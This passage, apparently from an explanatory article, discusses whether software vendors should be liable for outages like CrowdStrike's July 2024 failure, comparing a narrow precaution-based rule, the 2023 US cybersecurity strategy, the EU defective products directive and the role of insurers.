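A narrower rule would avoid much of this by making vendors liable, up to a share of their revenue, only if they had skipped basic precautions such as testing each file on a real machine and releasing it in stages. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed something similar, with protection from lawsuits for companies that develop software carefully, but Congress has not passed such a law. A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, but it does not let businesses claim for lost revenue, so it would not help an airline in Delta's position.

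The narrow rule is the better option because it targets precautions that cost little compared with the damage they prevent, and it still lets a careful vendor send urgent files quickly. However, somebody has to write the list of precautions and keep it current. A list written before July 2024 might have required staged releases for programs but not for pattern files, as CrowdStrike's own procedures did. Insurers could adjust faster than legislators. Geller suggests they might charge less to customers whose security software runs outside the kernel. But insurers covered only a small part of the 2024 losses, so they have limited reason to press for this change.
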